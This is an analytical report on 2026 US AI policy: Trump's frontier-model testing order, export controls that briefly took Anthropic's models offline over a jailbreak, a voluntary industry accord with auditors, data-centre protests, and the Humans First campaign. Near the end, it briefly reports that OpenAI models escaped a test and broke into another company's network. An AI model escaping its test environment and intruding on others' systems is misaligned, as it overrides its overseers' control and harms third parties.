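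The signatory Jason Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to the order in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). Aguirre called it "an important step in the right direction" but said voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the most powerful systems to undergo a mandatory review before release, and he wanted the government to be able to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

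That is very close to the letter's demand, but the two would differ if the review period ended before officials had approved or objected to a model. The company would still have to wait for an answer under the letter's approval system, but it might be able to release the model under a mandatory review with a power to block.

Opponents of strict rules were pleased too. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, commended Trump on behalf of the America First Policy Institute and stressed that testing would be "voluntary and timely". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), was glad that the order did not copy the government's approval process for new drugs. The Miami Herald reported that Kent Walker of Google called the order "an important step forward", almost the same words Aguirre used.

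Google and the Future of Life Institute could both call the order a step because it left open what policy would follow. A company could see it as a modest arrangement that would prevent something stricter, while Aguirre could see it as the start of a compulsory system.

### Export controls and a confidential framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

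Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter of 4 August, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

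Officials had shown they could take a frontier model off the market without the approval system the signatories wanted, but they did so after its release and without published standards.

The senators asked who made these decisions, under what legal authority, and how a company could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models and noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise is some evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't show whether any customers switched.

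The 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework had passed three days before the senators wrote. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump in a letter hosted by ARI (2026) to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might need to keep some details secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could help those companies entrench themselves. Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI signed, as did the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

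In May, Steinhauser asked Trump to make government approval compulsory, but by September his organisation was asking to see the rules of a voluntary review. This does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind, since a coalition that includes Americans for Prosperity was unlikely to agree on licensing.

### The September accord and the auditors

In mid-September Trump was still publicly rejecting alarm about AI. Toldi (2026), in *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*, reported for Fox News Radio that prominent people in technology had warned that humans could lose control of frontier systems, and that the president disagreed. By then some heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

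On 29 September the White House and AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord. Reuters reported that month that outside auditors for the companies are due by 31 December.

Outside auditors could address part of the signatories' complaint that companies judge their own work. But auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Publicly traded companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The AI companies' commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who finds a dangerous model can't stop its release.

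### 142 protests and a wet Saturday in New Jersey

Humans First turned to data centres soon after Trump signed the June order. On 18 June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that the group was planning a national day of protest for a month later. Kremer predicted in an opinion article that the issue would power another Tea Party revolution.

Opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Texas was on course to have the most. Volcovici and Baertlein's preview of the day, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (2026), cited a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 14% of respondents would support an AI data centre in their own community. Local officials had sometimes signed non-disclosure agreements with developers,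 so residents learned about projects late. Kremer said people "just woke up one day" and found they were getting "this monstrosity".

The organisers wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect water and other resources, and answer for broken promises. They also wanted "well-paid union jobs", an unusual request from a group led by a founder of the Tea Party. Kremer did not support moratoriums such as New York's.

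Turnout is much harder to establish than the number of protests. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported that Chris Barron, the Humans First spokesman, had no national turnout figure on the day, and that attendance was lower than expected in some places. It described "a small knot of protesters" in Atlanta, in Kremer's home state.

Reporters from Transformer and The New Republic watched the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where the company CoreWeave planned a data centre. Transformer counted more than 30 people, who came out in wildfire smoke and heavy rain and marched from the municipal building to the site in the early afternoon. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes them chanting "We want water, not AI!" as the downpour began. A New York Post writer in a Cato Institute jacket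 thought the protesters were mostly on the left, but The New Republic's reporter was less sure.

If Kenilworth's turnout was typical, about 4,300 people protested across the country. That is a rough estimate from one town on a very wet day, but it is far below the tens of thousands who joined the Tea Party march on Washington in 2009. But the 142 groups were spread across most of the country, and a few dozen determined residents can make a difference at a borough council meeting.

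The people in Kenilworth also wanted data centre development to stop, while Humans First wanted only a fairer deal. Renee Spaziani, the local organiser, was already campaigning against the data centre when she saw a Facebook advertisement for the day of protest, for which Humans First had supplied the date and name. Transformer found no record that the group had paid for the advertisement.

None of this would get frontier models tested. Blocking a data centre might delay a company's next model by limiting its computing power, but the company could build elsewhere, and the model would be no safer. The protests could still help the signatories if they gave Kremer more influence with politicians. Four days after the protests, she spoke to lawmakers in Congress about AI safety as well as data centres.

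### The bus tour and Bernie Sanders

In September Humans First took its campaign on a bus tour, as Kremer had done with Tea Party Express. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, reported that the "AI Data Center Revolt" bus would pass through states important to the midterm elections. The tour made things harder for Republican candidates in close races, who were already caught between Trump's support for data centres and voters' opposition to them. Raju (2026), in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*, reported that the bus had reached Lincoln, Illinois, by late September.

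On 15 September, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both spoke at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* used the phrase "humans first" in its headline, but the Future of Life Institute organised the event.

Bannon and Sanders both attacked the power of technology companies. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". Kremer had split from her progressive partners in April partly because their followers disagreed about Trump, and she would have found it difficult to share a platform with someone who said that.

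They disagreed most clearly about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, which would get no chips and no access to American technology. The United States could do both, as it did when it limited technology sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. But a treaty needs some trust and a way to inspect the other side's laboratories, and Bannon's quarantine would make both harder to get.

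Sanders also announced that he would introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Eleven months earlier, Bannon had signed a statement calling for such a ban, so the two were closer on this subject than their speeches about China suggest.

### The "America First AI Policy" platform

In mid-October, Humans First published a platform called "America First AI Policy". Gold reported that it proposed export controls and visa restrictions.

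Export controls fit the signatories' earlier statements. In May, they had accused AI companies of discussing sales of their best models to foreign countries. The proposal also matches what Bannon had said a month earlier, and it gives Humans First a better answer to the charge that AI rules would hand China the lead.

Visa restrictions depart further from the letter. They could protect American programmers from competition or keep foreign spies out of AI laboratories, and these purposes would require quite different rules. Either kind of rule could slow American companies, which employ many researchers from abroad. Anthropic's shutdown in June shows the risk of broad rules on nationality, since an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

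In November Steinhauser's organisation, the Alliance, joined the lawsuit to freeze new models from several leading AI companies. That remedy is considerably more drastic than the letter's proposal, which would have let companies release any model that passed vetting.

### Did the letter have any influence?

The White House moved towards reviewing frontier models in the same weeks that the signatories asked it to, but the letter probably didn't cause the change. Humans First sent the letter on 15 May. The White House's own order was due to be signed on 21 May, and officials had by then been negotiating it for weeks. The Washington Examiner noted that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed, before the letter appeared, to give the government early access to their models.

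Kahn links the order to Mythos, whose hacking abilities gave officials a reason to act regardless of what Trump's supporters thought. The order's narrow focus on cyber capabilities fits that explanation well. If the letter had shaped the text, we might expect the tests to reflect at least some of its concern about bioweapons or elections.

The order also didn't move closer to what the letter asked for after Trump received it. The clearest known change cut the time for testing from 90 days to 30. The signatories hadn't asked for a particular number of days, but the cut is hard to see as a concession to them. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks appear to have influenced the order much more through a few phone calls.

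The letter may have helped, less visibly, to keep Trump from abandoning the order after 21 May. He signed a version of it twelve days later. Officials who favoured testing could cite the letter and the polls as evidence that his voters would not punish him for signing. But those officials also had the support of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the shorter review may have satisfied enough of the industry. Only the drafts, or an account from someone present, could show which of these mattered.

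Administration sources dismissed Humans First. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* quoted one as saying that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The source was anonymous and had an obvious motive to belittle the group, which was organising protests against the data centres Trump supports. Still, Barron didn't name anyone in the White House who listened to the group. He answered that it had been loyal from the beginning and that he was confident Trump would come to understand what his base wanted.

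Kremer seems to have had some access once. Transformer reports that she was invited to the Oval Office for the night before the 2019 State of the Union address. The Axios source was also talking about Humans First, not Bannon, who has his own audience and his own history with Trump. So the remark is fairly good evidence that the group lacked influence that summer, but weaker evidence about the individual signatories.

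The letter is even harder to connect with the September accord. In the four months between them, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network, and heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown. Either development would have given the White House a stronger reason to seek commitments than the letter.

Humans First may have had better prospects with Republican candidates than with Trump, who can't run for president again. A candidate in a close race has to care about a few thousand rural voters who are angry about a data centre. But those voters would be more likely to win a promise about water or electricity bills than federal testing of AI models for bioweapons risks.
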